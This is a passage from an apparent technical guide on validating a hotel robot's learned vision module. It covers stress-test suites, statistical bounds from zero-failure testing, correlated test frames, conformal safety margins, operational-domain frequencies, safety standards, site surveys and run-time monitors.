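| Low contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Everyday objects in unusual settings | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 copies varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. Size and extra data made the larger network much better on every test, but its copies still varied almost 20 times as much on low-contrast images as on ordinary ones.

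Average accuracy captures only part of the difference between copies. On photographs of everyday objects in unusual settings, the accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied by only 0.2 points, yet two copies disagreed on 51% of the images, compared with 16% of ordinary photographs. Two copies of the linen robot's module could therefore miss the same number of bags in a new hotel but miss different ones.

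Within each group, a copy's score on one kind of edit barely predicted its score on another, which is the most important result for a stress suite. For example, the copy that did best on low contrast was no more likely than the others to do well on motion blur.

This is consistent with the straight lines that Miller and colleagues found. They compared models of very different quality, and a much better model tends to be better everywhere, as BiT was. D'Amour and colleagues compared models of equal quality, where the differences between tests were mostly luck. A maker deciding between last year's network and a far better one can therefore expect some of the gain to carry over. But if the maker is choosing between two nearly equal versions, a pass on contrast isn't evidence about blur.

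The team found the same thing in systems meant for clinics. It trained ten copies of a network that looks for eye disease in photographs of the retina. The copies' performance varied more on a camera type missing from the training data than on the ordinary test. Two of the copies gave probabilities that were almost equally reliable on the familiar cameras but clearly differed in reliability on the new one.

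A pass applies only to the trained copy that was tested, not to the design. If the maker retrains the module, even with the same images and settings, it has to run the suite again. It should probably also rerun the suite if its supplier changes the camera.

### Robot policies in 2026

Recent robots often use one large network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) studies detectors that warn when such a network is about to fail. The detector computes a risk score from the network's internal activity and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold set from earlier successful runs. If new conditions change the usual scores, the threshold is wrong.

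At the start of the work, the team ran a small test of a published version of a network called π₀ on its own robot arm. The arm had the type of set-up that version was meant for, but no runs succeeded, and the team had to retrain the network on 20 demonstrations. Another network, π₀-FAST, succeeded in some runs without retraining.

The team then added runs altered with clutter, unfamiliar objects and reworded instructions to the data used to build the detector, and tested the updated detector on the real arm under larger changes. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that were right. Each score is averaged over nine threshold settings.

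| Detector | π₀ | π₀-FAST |
|---|---|---|
| Set up on familiar runs only | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| Altered runs added | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| Alarm on every run | 0.73 | 0.77 |

Adding hard cases helped for both networks, but for π₀, an alarm that always sounds would have scored higher than either detector. Such an alarm gets a high F1 score when failures are common, and its score here implies that about 58% of the runs failed. Even so, nobody could have relied on either detector for π₀.

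It is also hard to tell how much of the gain is transfer to conditions that were not among the alterations. Clutter and unfamiliar objects were in both the alterations and the final test, while changed lighting and new tasks were only in the test, and the averages combine all of these conditions. The result supports including varied hard cases in a robot's training, but it does not show whether training with clutter helps with changed lighting.

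### When the suite becomes a training target

All of this assumes that the suite fairly samples the module's behaviour in the conditions it covers. That stops being true once engineers have used the suite's results to guide their work too many times.

The simplest way for a score to rise without the module improving is for the maker to pick the version that scores best. Suppose the maker trains 20 versions that would each find 90% of obstacles in conditions like those in the suite, and the suite has 150 scenes. A version's score will typically be off by about 2.4 points by chance alone. If the versions vary independently, the best of the 20 will score about 94.6% on average. The maker will report that score, although the version is no better than the other 19.

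A version can also be truly better under the tested conditions without being better under any others. In the experiment by D'Amour and colleagues, if the scores of the 50 ResNet-50 copies were normally distributed, the best copy on images with coarse pixels would have scored roughly five points above the average. It would also do well on new images with coarse pixels. But because results on one test barely predicted results on another, choosing that copy would help little, if at all, with motion blur.

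Engineers also train on what they test. If the module misses a shoe on the hall's grey vinyl, they will add pictures of shoes on that vinyl to the training set. The next version passes, perhaps because it has learned that particular floor.

Kidd and Spivey worry that something like this has happened with cars. They suggest that test organisations' use of dummies with a common specification may encourage makers to design detection narrowly around them. The dummies in the standard IIHS test wear black shirts and blue trousers. In the night version of that test, the CR-V had earned an "advanced" rating and the Forester a "superior" one. In the clothing study, the CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of its runs. This doesn't prove that Honda tuned its system to the test, since the CR-V also did badly with plain black clothes and dipped headlights.

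AAA's night tests provide contrary evidence. In 2019, none of the four cars tested avoided the dummy in any run. In 2025, AAA repeated the procedure with newer versions of those cars, and they avoided the dummy in 12 of 20 runs. When the dummy wore high-visibility clothes, which weren't part of the 2019 test, they avoided it in 13 of 20. So progress on a known test went along with progress on a variation of it for every car except the Accord, and public tests may well have been part of the reason.

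Suites built from one module's failures can also exaggerate how much later modules have improved. ImageNet-A contains photographs that its creators chose because a ResNet-50 got them wrong. Taori and colleagues found that networks less accurate than ResNet-50 on ordinary images did little better than chance on ImageNet-A, while better networks improved by at least eight points for every point they gained on ordinary images. If the linen robot's maker tests version 2 on scenes that version 1 failed, version 2 will probably look like a huge advance, mainly because the scenes were chosen for version 1's failures.

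The maker should still keep those scenes, because they show whether an old fault has come back, but it can't count them as evidence about new hotels. To get that evidence, it needs a second set of floors, obstacles and lamps that the engineers never see, and it should record every run of the module on that set. If the module fails there and the engineers look at the pictures to find out why, the set has become part of development and the maker has to replace it.

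The maker can also test transfer directly. It removes every scene with glare from both the training images and the suite, develops the module until it passes the remaining scenes, and then tests it on glare. If the module passes, the maker has some evidence that it can handle a kind of condition it was not trained on. The maker can repeat this with patterns and with low contrast, but must retrain the module each time. If the module fails whenever a hazard is new to it, a pass on the full suite should give the maker very little confidence about the mirrored lobby.

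## How many venues must be tested to support a failure rate?

A customer considering the linen robot may ask in what share of hotels its vision module will fail. To estimate this, the maker has to define a failure and test in hotels picked at random from those where the robot might work. Suppose each test is a week's normal work in one hotel, during which testers leave 50 ordinary objects on the route. The hotel counts as a failure if the robot hits any of them because the module missed it.

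Let p be the share of all such hotels in which the module would fail. If the maker picks n hotels independently, the chance that all of them pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. A high p makes a clean result unlikely, so the maker can rule out every p for which that chance is below 5%. The highest value it can't rule out, at 95% confidence, is

p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Hotels tested without a failure | Share of hotels that may still fail |
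|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

For large n, the limit is close to 3/n. A module that fails in one hotel in eight could still pass in all 20 hotels tested.

The 95% describes how often such tests mislead, not the probability that this particular module is good, which also depends on what the maker believed beforehand. If many makers each tested a module that fails in 13.9% of hotels, about one in 20 of them would get 20 clean results. If every value of p seemed equally plausible at the start, the chance that a module with n clean results will also pass in the next n hotels is (n + 1)/(2n + 1). For 20 hotels, this is 51%.

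Even a module that fails in only 1% of hotels has just a 55% chance of passing 59 in a row. The maker can allow for one failure, but it then needs 93 hotels instead of 59 to support a rate of 5%, and 473 instead of 299 to support 1%. It has to decide whether to allow a failure before testing starts. If engineers retrain the module after a failure, the count starts again, because the earlier passes were by a different trained copy.

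Wiesbrock gives a formula for planning a test that limits both risks, rejecting a good module and accepting a bad one:

n ≥ (z₁ × √(p(1 − p)) + z₂ × √(p₀(1 − p₀)))² / (p₀ − p)²

Here p₀ is the highest acceptable failure rate, p is the failure rate the maker expects, and z₁ and z₂ are both 1.645 if the maker accepts a 5% risk of each mistake. With a highest acceptable rate of 5% and an expected rate of 2.5%, the maker needs to test 606 hotels.

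### Ten thousand frames from ten hotels

The formula assumes independent trials, so the maker should count hotels, even though it has few hotels and many pictures. Frames from one building are not independent. They show the same carpet under the same lamps, often through the same smear on the lens, and a module that mistakes one medallion for a bag will probably make the same mistake at the next. If the module makes no errors on 10,000 frames, the formula gives a limit of 0.03%, but that limit is valid only if the frames are independent.

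The correlation ρ measures this dependence. It is 0 if the result on one frame doesn't help to predict the result on another frame from the same venue, and 1 if all the frames from a venue succeed or fail together. For k venues with m frames each, the number of independent frames that would measure the average error rate equally well is

n_eff = k × m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

With 10 venues, 1,000 frames each and a correlation of 0.2, the effective sample size is 10,000/200.8, or about 50 frames. A correlation of 0.2 isn't extreme. If the module errs on 5% of frames overall, it means that when the module errs on one frame, the chance of an error on another frame from the same venue is 24%.

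Taking more pictures in the same ten hotels barely helps. A hundred frames from each hotel, 1,000 in total, are equivalent to about 48 independent frames, and no number of frames from those hotels can be equivalent to more than 10/0.2 = 50. Taking the same 1,000 frames across 100 hotels, ten from each, is equivalent to about 357 independent frames.

This formula describes how precisely the frames measure an average, and it is only a rough guide when there have been no errors. In that case the maker also has no data from which to estimate ρ, the correlation between frames. Counting venues is safer because it doesn't require that estimate. Ten hotels without errors then support only the claim that the module fails in at most 25.9% of hotels.

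A study of car detection shows how much the choice of unit can matter. In *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, Patel and Jung (2026) tested neural networks that find cars in laser-scanner data from KITTI and nuScenes, two public collections of recorded drives. A nuScenes scene lasts about 20 seconds and has labelled frames half a second apart, so neighbouring frames show the same cars from almost the same position.

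The researchers ran 240 comparisons to test whether a detector kept its false detections below a limit under various conditions. They could settle 168 of the comparisons when they counted every frame as independent, but only five when they counted each recording as one unit, and those five all used a loose limit of 10%. Supporting a limit of 1% would have taken at least 299 recordings to set up the detector and another 368 to test it at the study's stricter confidence level. By comparison, the nuScenes validation set has 150 scenes and KITTI has 45 drives.

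Even whole recordings may depend on one another. Patel and Jung note that some nuScenes scenes come from the same continuous log and share the vehicle, day and weather. Similarly, ten hotels of one chain may all have the same carpet, so the maker would learn little from the tenth that the first hadn't already shown.

Salako (2022) warns in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* that, in the worst case, ignoring even the slightest correlation between failures can produce dangerously optimistic claims about software reliability. A companion paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), finds that assuming independence sometimes makes little or no difference and sometimes makes too much difference to ignore.

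The companion paper also reports the surprising result that a record with no failures can give less confidence in a low failure rate than a record with some. This is probably because an assessor would expect a long run of identical results if all the tests were really the same test. A failure among the passes is evidence that the tests differ.

### The limits of testing for very rare failures

The specification for stereo cameras that guard factory machines allows a miss probability of 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. Supporting that figure by testing alone would take about ten million independent trials without a miss, or almost 20 years at one trial a minute, day and night. The camera's manufacturer can calculate the figure instead, but that calculation doesn't work for the linen robot's learned module.

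The problem is well known in aviation. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers software that is allowed to fail with a probability of only 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour flight, which means it would run for an average of 10¹⁰ hours before failing. Testing until the first failure would take over a million years with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once, and one failure would still be too few for a reliable estimate.

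Butler and Finelli of NASA also examined a popular shortcut called a reliability growth model. Engineers remove bugs one at a time, record how the failure rate falls and extend the trend. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first bug was removed to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 bugs had been removed, but the last would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years of testing.

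Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, observe that developers of the most critical software usually don't rigorously demonstrate that it meets its numerical targets. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood concludes that only "relatively modest" levels of reliability can be justified scientifically. The general safety standard IEC 61508 nevertheless recommends statistical testing, most strongly for the most demanding safety functions. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard also recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

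These arguments are about failures that could bring down an aircraft. A much higher failure rate is acceptable for a slow robot that occasionally bumps into a laundry bag, and tests in a few hundred hotels might be enough to support that rate. If the robot could seriously injure someone, the acceptable rate would be far lower, and it seems unlikely that hotel trials alone could ever support it.

The maker is also limited by its supply of pictures from new hotels, whereas NASA is limited by testing time. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a month and testers can try an input in a tenth of a second, even the 10⁻⁹ target takes only 16 days to test. A vision module can likewise process pictures much faster than a robot collects them. A simulator can supply any number of new scenes, but their statistics are those of the simulator, not of real hotels.

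### A guarantee for rooms the robot has not seen

Engineers can adjust a module's output until the failure rate is low enough, instead of measuring how often it fails. In *Perceive With Confidence*, Mei, Dixit and colleagues do this for a four-legged robot that must cross a room without hitting the furniture. They use conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past errors to set a limit on the next one.

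The robot's detector draws boxes around the obstacles it finds, and some boxes are too small or in the wrong place. The team created 400 simulated rooms with one to five chairs each. For every room, they calculated the smallest margin that, added to all the boxes, would cover every chair in view. The margin had to be large enough at each of 400 robot positions, so that the result would hold whichever route the planner chose.

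This gave 400 margins, one per room, which the team sorted by size. If a new room comes from the same source, its required margin is equally likely to fall anywhere in that order. The basic method therefore uses the 341st margin, which covers a new room with a probability of at least 85%. The team used a slightly stricter version, which allows for an unlucky choice of calibration rooms and holds with 99% confidence. The resulting margin was 75 cm.

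In 100 new simulated rooms, the robot had no collisions. The team also calculated a margin that was right on average over positions, instead of at the worst position in each room. This margin was only 5 cm, and with it the robot missed obstacles more often than the chosen limit allowed. In 30 real rooms, the robot avoided collisions in 90% of runs with the larger margin, but hit a chair in half of its runs with the average margin.

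The guarantee uses the same arithmetic as the zero-failure bound. If the team had used the largest of its 400 margins, all 400 calibration rooms would have passed, and at 99% confidence at most 1.1% of new rooms would fail. But a margin big enough for the worst room might leave the robot no way through many of the others. The method turns failures to danger into nuisance failures, and achieving a low failure rate puts a lot of floor space off limits to the robot.

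The method's main assumption is that the calibration rooms and the rooms where the robot is used are drawn independently from the same distribution. Mei and colleagues ask for calibration rooms that represent those where the robot will work. The linen robot's maker would therefore need several hundred hotels, or simulated copies of them, chosen to represent hotels it hasn't sold to yet. The guarantee doesn't cover a mirrored lobby unlike anything in the calibration set. The method also assumes that obstacles don't move, so the guarantee doesn't cover encounters with walking guests.

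The hardware trials did not strictly meet the assumption either. The real rooms had four to eight chairs and a real sensor, while the calibration rooms had at most five chairs and a simulated one. The good result suggests the margin tolerates some mismatch, but with three collisions in 30 rooms, the true rate could still be as high as 24%. When the team sped the robot up from 0.4 to 1.5 m/s, it collided in three of 15 rooms (20%), above the 15% limit, though with so few rooms this could be chance.

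### Why a stress suite gives no failure rate

A maker that has built a stress suite might hope to get a failure rate from it without visiting hundreds of hotels. To see what is missing, suppose that every encounter with an obstacle falls under exactly one condition. The overall failure probability is then

P(failure) = Σ w_c × f_c + w_u × f_u

where w_c is the share of encounters that happen under condition c, f_c is the probability that the module fails there, and w_u and f_u are the same quantities for unlisted conditions. The figures in this table are invented.

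| Condition | Share of encounters | Failure probability | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain floor, ordinary light | 75% | 0.1% | 0.08% |
| Patterned floor | 12% | 1% | 0.12% |
| Glare | 6% | 3% | 0.18% |
| Obstacle nearly matches the floor | 2% | 10% | 0.20% |
| Unlisted | 5% | Unknown | 0% to 5% |

The listed conditions contribute about 0.6% in total, so the overall failure rate is between about 0.6% and 5.6%. Even if the module never failed in a listed condition, the rate could be as high as 5%. That would require it to fail at every unlisted encounter, which is unlikely, but the suite gives the maker no basis for claiming a smaller maximum.

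A suite can help to estimate the failure probability under each condition if it has enough independent scenes for that condition. Ten scenes with patterned floors and no failures are still consistent with a failure probability of up to 25.9% on such floors. The suite can't be used to estimate how common each condition is among venues. In the array of fifteen tests for the linen robot, a third of the scenes have a polished floor because the floor factor has three levels, and they would even if hardly any hotels had polished floors.

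The unlisted share is hard to measure because nobody has described what it contains. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) notes that descriptions of an ODD are often incomplete because real environments are so complex, and proposes deriving the description automatically from data. This may find conditions that engineers overlooked, but presumably only if the data contain them.

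The maker can estimate the share of spots with unrecorded conditions using the Good-Turing method, which divides the number of conditions seen exactly once by the number of observations. Suppose engineers visit 200 random hotels, describe one random spot on the robot's route in each, and find ten conditions that occur only once. About 5% of spots in other hotels will then show a condition they haven't recorded. The estimate covers only conditions that engineers would recognise as different, but a learned module may react to differences that people don't notice.

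### Adding the frequencies

Wiesbrock's proposal to attach probabilities to an ODD would supply the missing shares. He starts with an ontology, a structured list of the things that can occur in the ODD and their properties. Engineers add how common each value of a property is and how the properties influence one another, and software calculates the probability of every combination from these figures. He calls the result a "probabilistically extended ontology". His worked example is a railway line, with its curves, signals and weather. For hotels, engineers might enter the shares of carpet, stone and vinyl floors, and a rule that stone floors and tall windows tend to occur together.

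Testers can then draw scenes from the model in realistic proportions, or re-weight results they already have, much as the maker could recalculate its overall score for a hotel with patterned carpet. Re-weighting adds no evidence. If a suite has 50 scenes with patterned floors, the figure for such floors still comes from those 50, and Wiesbrock notes that testers have to recalculate their confidence levels. They also need tests for every combination that isn't negligibly rare, and each combination has to be specific enough that the failure rate is about the same throughout it. Wiesbrock concedes that engineers can hardly achieve this systematically, but argues that any approximation is better than none. He is probably right for an overall average, but for a rare and difficult condition the result depends heavily on an estimated frequency that may be little more than a guess. If obstacles that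 match the floor make up 6% of encounters instead of 2%, their contribution in the table triples.

An average can also meet a target while one group does badly. In another of Wiesbrock's examples, a railway system may miss at most one person in 100 million. It misses people with light skin far less often than this limit allows, but people with dark skin twice as often as it allows. If the groups are equally large, the system meets the target on average and fails it for half the population. He concludes that such a target has to hold for each group separately. Similarly, a vision module can meet a target averaged over all hotels and still fail too often in a hotel with patterned carpet throughout.

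In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) divide the ODD into situations, such as fog at dawn or dusk, estimate a success rate for each, and weight the rates by how often the situations occur. They tried the method on a network that detects people in pictures taken from cars.

| Situation | People in the pictures | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| All situations together | 24,650 | 65% |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 65% |
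| Rain, night | 375 | 58% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 23% |

The overall success rate looks very precise because it comes from nearly 25,000 people, but it does not show that the rate in fog is much lower. With so few examples in fog, the rate there could be anywhere from about 8% to 45%. Herd and colleagues estimate it at 25%, because their method starts by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. These additions affect the estimate most when data are very scarce. The pictures contained only one truck in fog at night, which the network missed, and the method estimates a success rate of 33%, with a warning that this is highly uncertain.

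The weighted average over all situations was the same as the simple average, but its estimated uncertainty, which includes uncertainty about how often each situation occurs, was about 21 times as large. The true uncertainty could be greater, because the method treats every person as an independent trial, and several of the 22 people may be in the same foggy picture.

### Does a target met in one condition hold in another?

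If the module meets a target failure rate in every condition separately, the maker doesn't need to know how often each condition occurs. As Patel and Jung point out, the overall failure rate is a weighted average of the rates in each condition, so it can't exceed the highest of them. A module that fails at most 1% of the time in each condition therefore fails at most 1% of the time under any mix of them. This argument doesn't cover unlisted conditions, and the tests within each condition have to resemble what happens there in use.

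Each condition needs its own full set of tests. With a 1% limit, ten conditions need at least 299 independent tests each. If the maker wants 95% confidence in all ten claims at once, it has to divide the permitted 5% risk of error among them, which raises the number to 528 per condition, or 5,280 in total.

Meeting the target in one condition and assuming that it holds in the others would take much less testing. Patel and Jung tested this assumption. Each detection came with a measure of uncertainty, and the software discarded detections whose uncertainty exceeded a cut-off. The researchers chose a cut-off that kept the average share of false detections below a limit in one condition, then applied it in another.

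When frames were counted as independent, cut-offs chosen on nearby cars or in clear weather often exceeded a 10% limit on distant cars or in rain. Cut-offs chosen in the harder condition stayed within that limit in the easier one, which fits the idea that a pass in hard conditions covers milder ones. But at a limit of 1%, one cut-off chosen on distant cars failed on nearby ones in three of five random divisions of the data. Almost none of these results remain when recordings are counted as independent instead of frames, so they are at most suggestive.

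At the same cut-off, the average share of false detections rose from 9% in clear weather to 17% in rain, because false detections were more common in rain and were spread differently over the frames. A good general score didn't reveal this problem, since the uncertainty measure separated correct from false detections about as well in rain as in clear weather.

Some cut-offs met the 1% limit in the new condition only by discarding most detections, keeping at most 29% of the correct ones. Patel and Jung therefore recommend a second target for missed objects. Every scene in the linen robot's suite has to run both with and without an obstacle for much the same reason.

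### One test instead of 299

Random testing is a slow way to find rare faults. Suppose the linen robot's module fails in any hotel with a mirrored lift lobby, and 1% of hotels have one. A random sample of 20 hotels has only an 18% chance of including such a hotel, and the maker needs to sample 299 for a 95% chance. If the stress suite includes a mock-up of a mirrored lobby, the maker can find the fault in one test, as long as the mock-up is realistic and the module fails there every time.

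If the maker knows how common a condition is, stress tests can also reduce the number of random tests it needs to support a failure rate. A module that passes in ten independent mirrored lobbies may still fail in up to 25.9% of such lobbies, but since only 1% of hotels have one, these failures add at most 0.26 percentage points to the share of hotels in which it fails. If the module passes ten tests on a carpet found in 40% of hotels, failures on that carpet could still add as much as 10.4 points, so the maker should use most of its hotel visits to test common conditions. For the owner of a hotel with a mirrored lobby, the relevant figure is still 25.9%.

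## What other evidence is needed before and during use?

A maker can't write a test for a condition that nobody has thought of, but it still has to judge how much risk remains from such conditions. ISO 21448, the road-vehicle standard on hazards that arise without component failure, treats this as a separate task. It divides scenarios into four areas, according to whether engineers know about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. The table applies these areas to the linen robot.

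| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A red suitcase on plain vinyl, which the module finds | A black rucksack on black matting, which it misses |
| Unknown | An odd carpet that nobody listed and that causes no errors | A mirrored lift lobby that nobody listed and that hides a bag |

A stress suite deals with the known hazardous area. The manufacturer tests each scenario, then improves the robot or narrows its ODD until the remaining risk is acceptable. For the unknown hazardous area, the standard calls for an argument that the risk is low enough. The manufacturer sets a limit on the remaining risk and a target that would be evidence of meeting it, such as a number of hours of driving without hazardous behaviour. It then looks for unexpected hazards through long drives, randomised tests and similar exploration, and keeps looking after the product is on sale.

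The boundary between known and unknown is less clear for a learned module than it appears in the table. A pass on some patterned carpets is little evidence about others, so a maker that has tested three has little reason to move all patterned carpets to the "known" row.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It requires manufacturers to derive safety requirements for the learned part, specify and check its training and test data, and analyse how it can fail. They combine the results in an assurance argument and maintain it during use. The linen robot's maker could apply the data requirement by listing the floors its images must include before collecting them.

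UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument that a product is acceptably safe, with evidence for each claim. The standard lists many topics that the argument must address, but it doesn't prescribe particular tests or pass marks. It also requires an independent assessment and safety performance indicators, which are measurements that can show during use that a claim is false.

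Suppose the linen robot's safety case rests on the claim that the module misses at most one bag in 200. If 100 robots each meet one bag a day, they meet about 3,000 a month and should miss at most about 15 on average. If their bumpers record 40 collisions with bags in a month, the claim is almost certainly false, regardless of the stress suite's results. If the bumpers record none, the maker still has to check that they would have registered a soft bag.

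These documents were written for vehicles or autonomous products generally, so a hotel robot's maker would mostly borrow from them, but EU machinery law applies to the robot directly. A new Machinery Regulation replaces the older directive on 20 January 2027, so in late 2026 makers sell under the directive while designing for the regulation. The regulation requires self-driving mobile machines to work in an enclosed zone or to detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles that could create a risk. It also requires an outside body to assess machine-learning systems with "self-evolving behaviour" that perform safety functions. It is debatable whether that includes a network that stops changing before it is sold.

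The EU's AI Act adds requirements for AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products, including that the data reflect the setting where the system will be used. These requirements do not yet apply as of late 2026. None of the rules specifies how many hotels the maker must test.

### Surveying the hotel

Once a hotel buys the robot, the maker can inspect the carpet there. Manufacturers' site instructions show what such an inspection has to cover. Tennant's *Environment Considerations*, for example, gives advice on using a robotic floor scrubber in office buildings, where it repeats routes taught by an operator.

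| At the site | Effect on the robot | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Reflective floor-to-ceiling windows | It may detect a false obstacle and stop | Stay 30–60 cm away and try a short route first |
| Temporary carpet, fake snow or seasonal signs | It may lose its position or fail to detect them | Put cones around small areas, otherwise teach a new route |
| Entrance mats and other objects under 4 inches (10 cm) high | It runs over them | Move them or change the route |
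| Vinyl floor stickers | It doesn't detect them | Keep the route away from fragile ones |

Following the advice on windows leaves a strip of floor uncleaned but prevents needless stops. The advice on low objects protects much less, because it depends on staff noticing every new mat. A hotel could keep a scrubber away from an entrance mat, but it can hardly promise that nobody will drop a sheet in a corridor where people handle linen all day. The linen robot must be able to detect the sheet or be designed so that running over it does no harm.

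A survey also describes the building only on the day of the visit. Consider a south-facing window whose top is 2.5 m above the floor, at 50 degrees north. At noon the sun is about 63 degrees above the horizon in late June and 17 degrees in late December. The distance that direct sunlight reaches across the floor is

distance = window height / tan(sun's elevation)

This gives 1.3 m in June and more than 8 m in December. An installer who visits in summer may approve a route that runs through full glare in winter. The installer can calculate this in advance, but the hotel has to tell the maker about a Christmas carpet or a new floor polish.

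Surveyors and cameras fail for somewhat different reasons. Surveyors can touch a mirror to check what it is, but if they work from the maker's checklist, they miss whatever it leaves out, and a floor that looks easy to them may be hard for the module. They should therefore take the robot's own camera along the whole route at several times of day, with bags and sheets in the most difficult places, and compare the module's labels with what was there.

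*Adapting to Context in Robot State Estimation* (Hu, 2018) uses "context" to mean all the influences on a perception system that its designers did not compensate for. A system that worked perfectly in laboratory tests can fail badly on site because the context is different. Engineers commonly respond by tuning the system's settings on site. Hu studies ways to automate this tuning for software that estimates a robot's position and motion, and notes that correct values to compare the estimates against are rarely available on site.

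Tuning can also invalidate the stress suite's results. If an installer raises the obstacle threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 to stop the linen robot reacting to medallions, the suite's results at 0.5 no longer apply. The maker can avoid this by offering installers a few fixed settings and running the whole suite on each.

### Ten months with a disinfection robot

Site testing takes a lot of work, even for a company with regular access to a building. Ortega and colleagues describe a field campaign with a disinfection robot that carries six ultraviolet lamps, which can harm people. The robot uses cameras covering all directions to detect people nearby and switch the lamps off, so a mistake by its vision system could expose someone to the light.

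The manufacturer, Kelo, tested the robot from June 2020 to April 2021. Developers ran informal exploratory sessions two or three times a week. When a feature seemed stable, they ran endurance tests full time for a week, with the robot or one of its parts running continuously. They began with the robot standing still, then had it turn, and later had it drive while detecting people. Working in stages made it easier to find which part had caused a failure.

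To limit the number of person-detection tests, the engineers made a table of sensors and distances and marked where they were confident of detection, confident of failure, or unsure. They ran most tests in the unsure cells and at their edges. This finds a sensor's limits efficiently if the engineers' confidence is justified. But it would miss a learned module's failures in the middle of the range where they were confident of detection.

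The campaign's 16 formal incident reports were overwhelmingly about hardware, while the ordinary test reports were mainly about software. A maker that read only the formal reports would have been misled about its software. Developers also invented new tests in response to what they saw, and ran more variations than the written procedures contained.

The specified person-detection tests all used one person in one naturally lit room. They varied distance, angle, posture and whether furniture or a wall hid part of the person. Ten months of work therefore produced little evidence about detection under evening lamps or in another building. This seems a serious gap for a robot that hospitals or offices might prefer to run at night.

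Record-keeping was another weakness. The campaign listed 1,656 log files, but test reports named only 116 of them. Developers matched files to reports by hand, which Ortega and colleagues describe as laborious and prone to error. A recording is of little use in a safety case if nobody can tell which software version and lighting it belongs to.

The team also found it useful to collect performance data before choosing pass marks. A maker can do this and still fix its criteria in advance by using early runs to learn what performance is achievable, setting the limit from the harm that errors would cause, and applying that limit only to later runs. Ortega and colleagues add that manual tests are expensive, that engineers can't create every corner case in the building they have, and that it is hard to know when they have tested enough.

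### Monitors that use the same camera

A run-time monitor is software that checks, while the robot works, whether the vision module can be trusted. It is the main protection against conditions that appear after the survey. Its value depends on how often it stays silent when the module is wrong:

P(unprotected miss) = P(module misses) × P(monitor is silent, given that the module misses)

Suppose the module misses 2% of bags and the monitor overlooks 10% of bad images. If the two fail independently, 0.2% of bags are missed without a warning. If both rely on the same cues, the monitor may give no warning for 80% of the module's misses, which raises that share to 1.6% of bags. Testing the monitor alone doesn't show which case applies. The maker has to collect the module's actual misses and count how many of them trigger a warning.

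A rule that counts white pixels is largely independent of what the module learned about bags, but it gives no warning about a sharp, well-lit picture of a sheet on pale vinyl. A bumper doesn't depend on light, but the sheet may slip under it and also lie below the beam of a laser scanner. Three quite different devices would then miss the same object because of its shape.

When a monitor does give a warning, the robot can slow down, stop or ask for help. Slowing is useful because the distance needed to stop is

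distance = v × t + v² / (2a)

where v is the speed, t is the reaction time and a is the braking deceleration. With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking at 0.5 m/s², a robot needs 40 cm to stop from 0.5 m/s and 7 cm from 0.15 m/s. If it hits something anyway, the slower robot has about one eleventh of the energy. Slowing doesn't help if the robot never detects the obstacle and simply pushes on.

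### Scoring each depth reading for glare

*Reliability-Guided RGB-D Sensor Fusion for Glare-Resilient Navigation Costmaps* describes a complete system of this kind for a depth camera. A costmap is a grid that a planner uses to look up where the robot may drive. Before any depth reading enters the grid, a small neural network gives it a reliability score between 0 and 1, based on the colour image, the depth, and the change in depth since the previous frame.

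During training, the target score for a pixel is

R* = exp(−|D − D*| / σ)

where D is the measured depth, D* is a reference depth and σ is the camera's normal error at that distance. At 2 m, σ is about 1.8 cm. A reading that is off by this amount gets a target of 0.37, while one that is off by 10 cm gets less than 0.01. In use, the system ignores all readings with scores below 0.3 and gives the others weight in proportion to their scores.

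An ignored reading neither adds an obstacle to the map nor clears one. If the robot has no earlier information about that part of the floor, the area stays unknown and the planner won't drive there. The robot also slows down from its usual limit of 0.5 m/s when too much of the picture is unreliable.

The tests covered polished corridors, glass walls and glossy tiles beside windows. Without glare, the new system and a standard mapping method completed every run. In mild glare, the new system completed 98.2% of runs and the standard method completed 81.5%. The table gives the results in severe glare, where the study also compared other methods. "Missed" is the share of occupied map cells that the method marked as free.

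| Method | False share of mapped obstacles | Free floor recognised | Missed | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard mapping | 43.2% | 51.5% | 1.2% | 28.6% |
| Camera maker's filters | 38.5% | 59.0% | 1.5% | 34.5% |
| Strict stereo-confidence filter | 8.5% | 41.0% | 0.8% | 55.1% |
| TDCNet, which fills in missing depth | 11.5% | 82.5% | 8.4% | 72.0% |
| HDCNet, which fills in missing depth | 9.2% | 86.0% | 6.5% | 81.5% |
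| Reliability scores | 5.6% | 89.7% | 1.8% | 91.4% |

The two networks that estimate missing depth helped the robot finish its route but marked far more real obstacles as free floor. The strict filter missed the fewest obstacles, but it recognised so little of the floor that the robot completed only about half its runs. The reliability scores gave the best compromise but still missed 50% more obstacle cells than the standard method. A maker that judged the system only by completed runs would overlook this small loss of protection.

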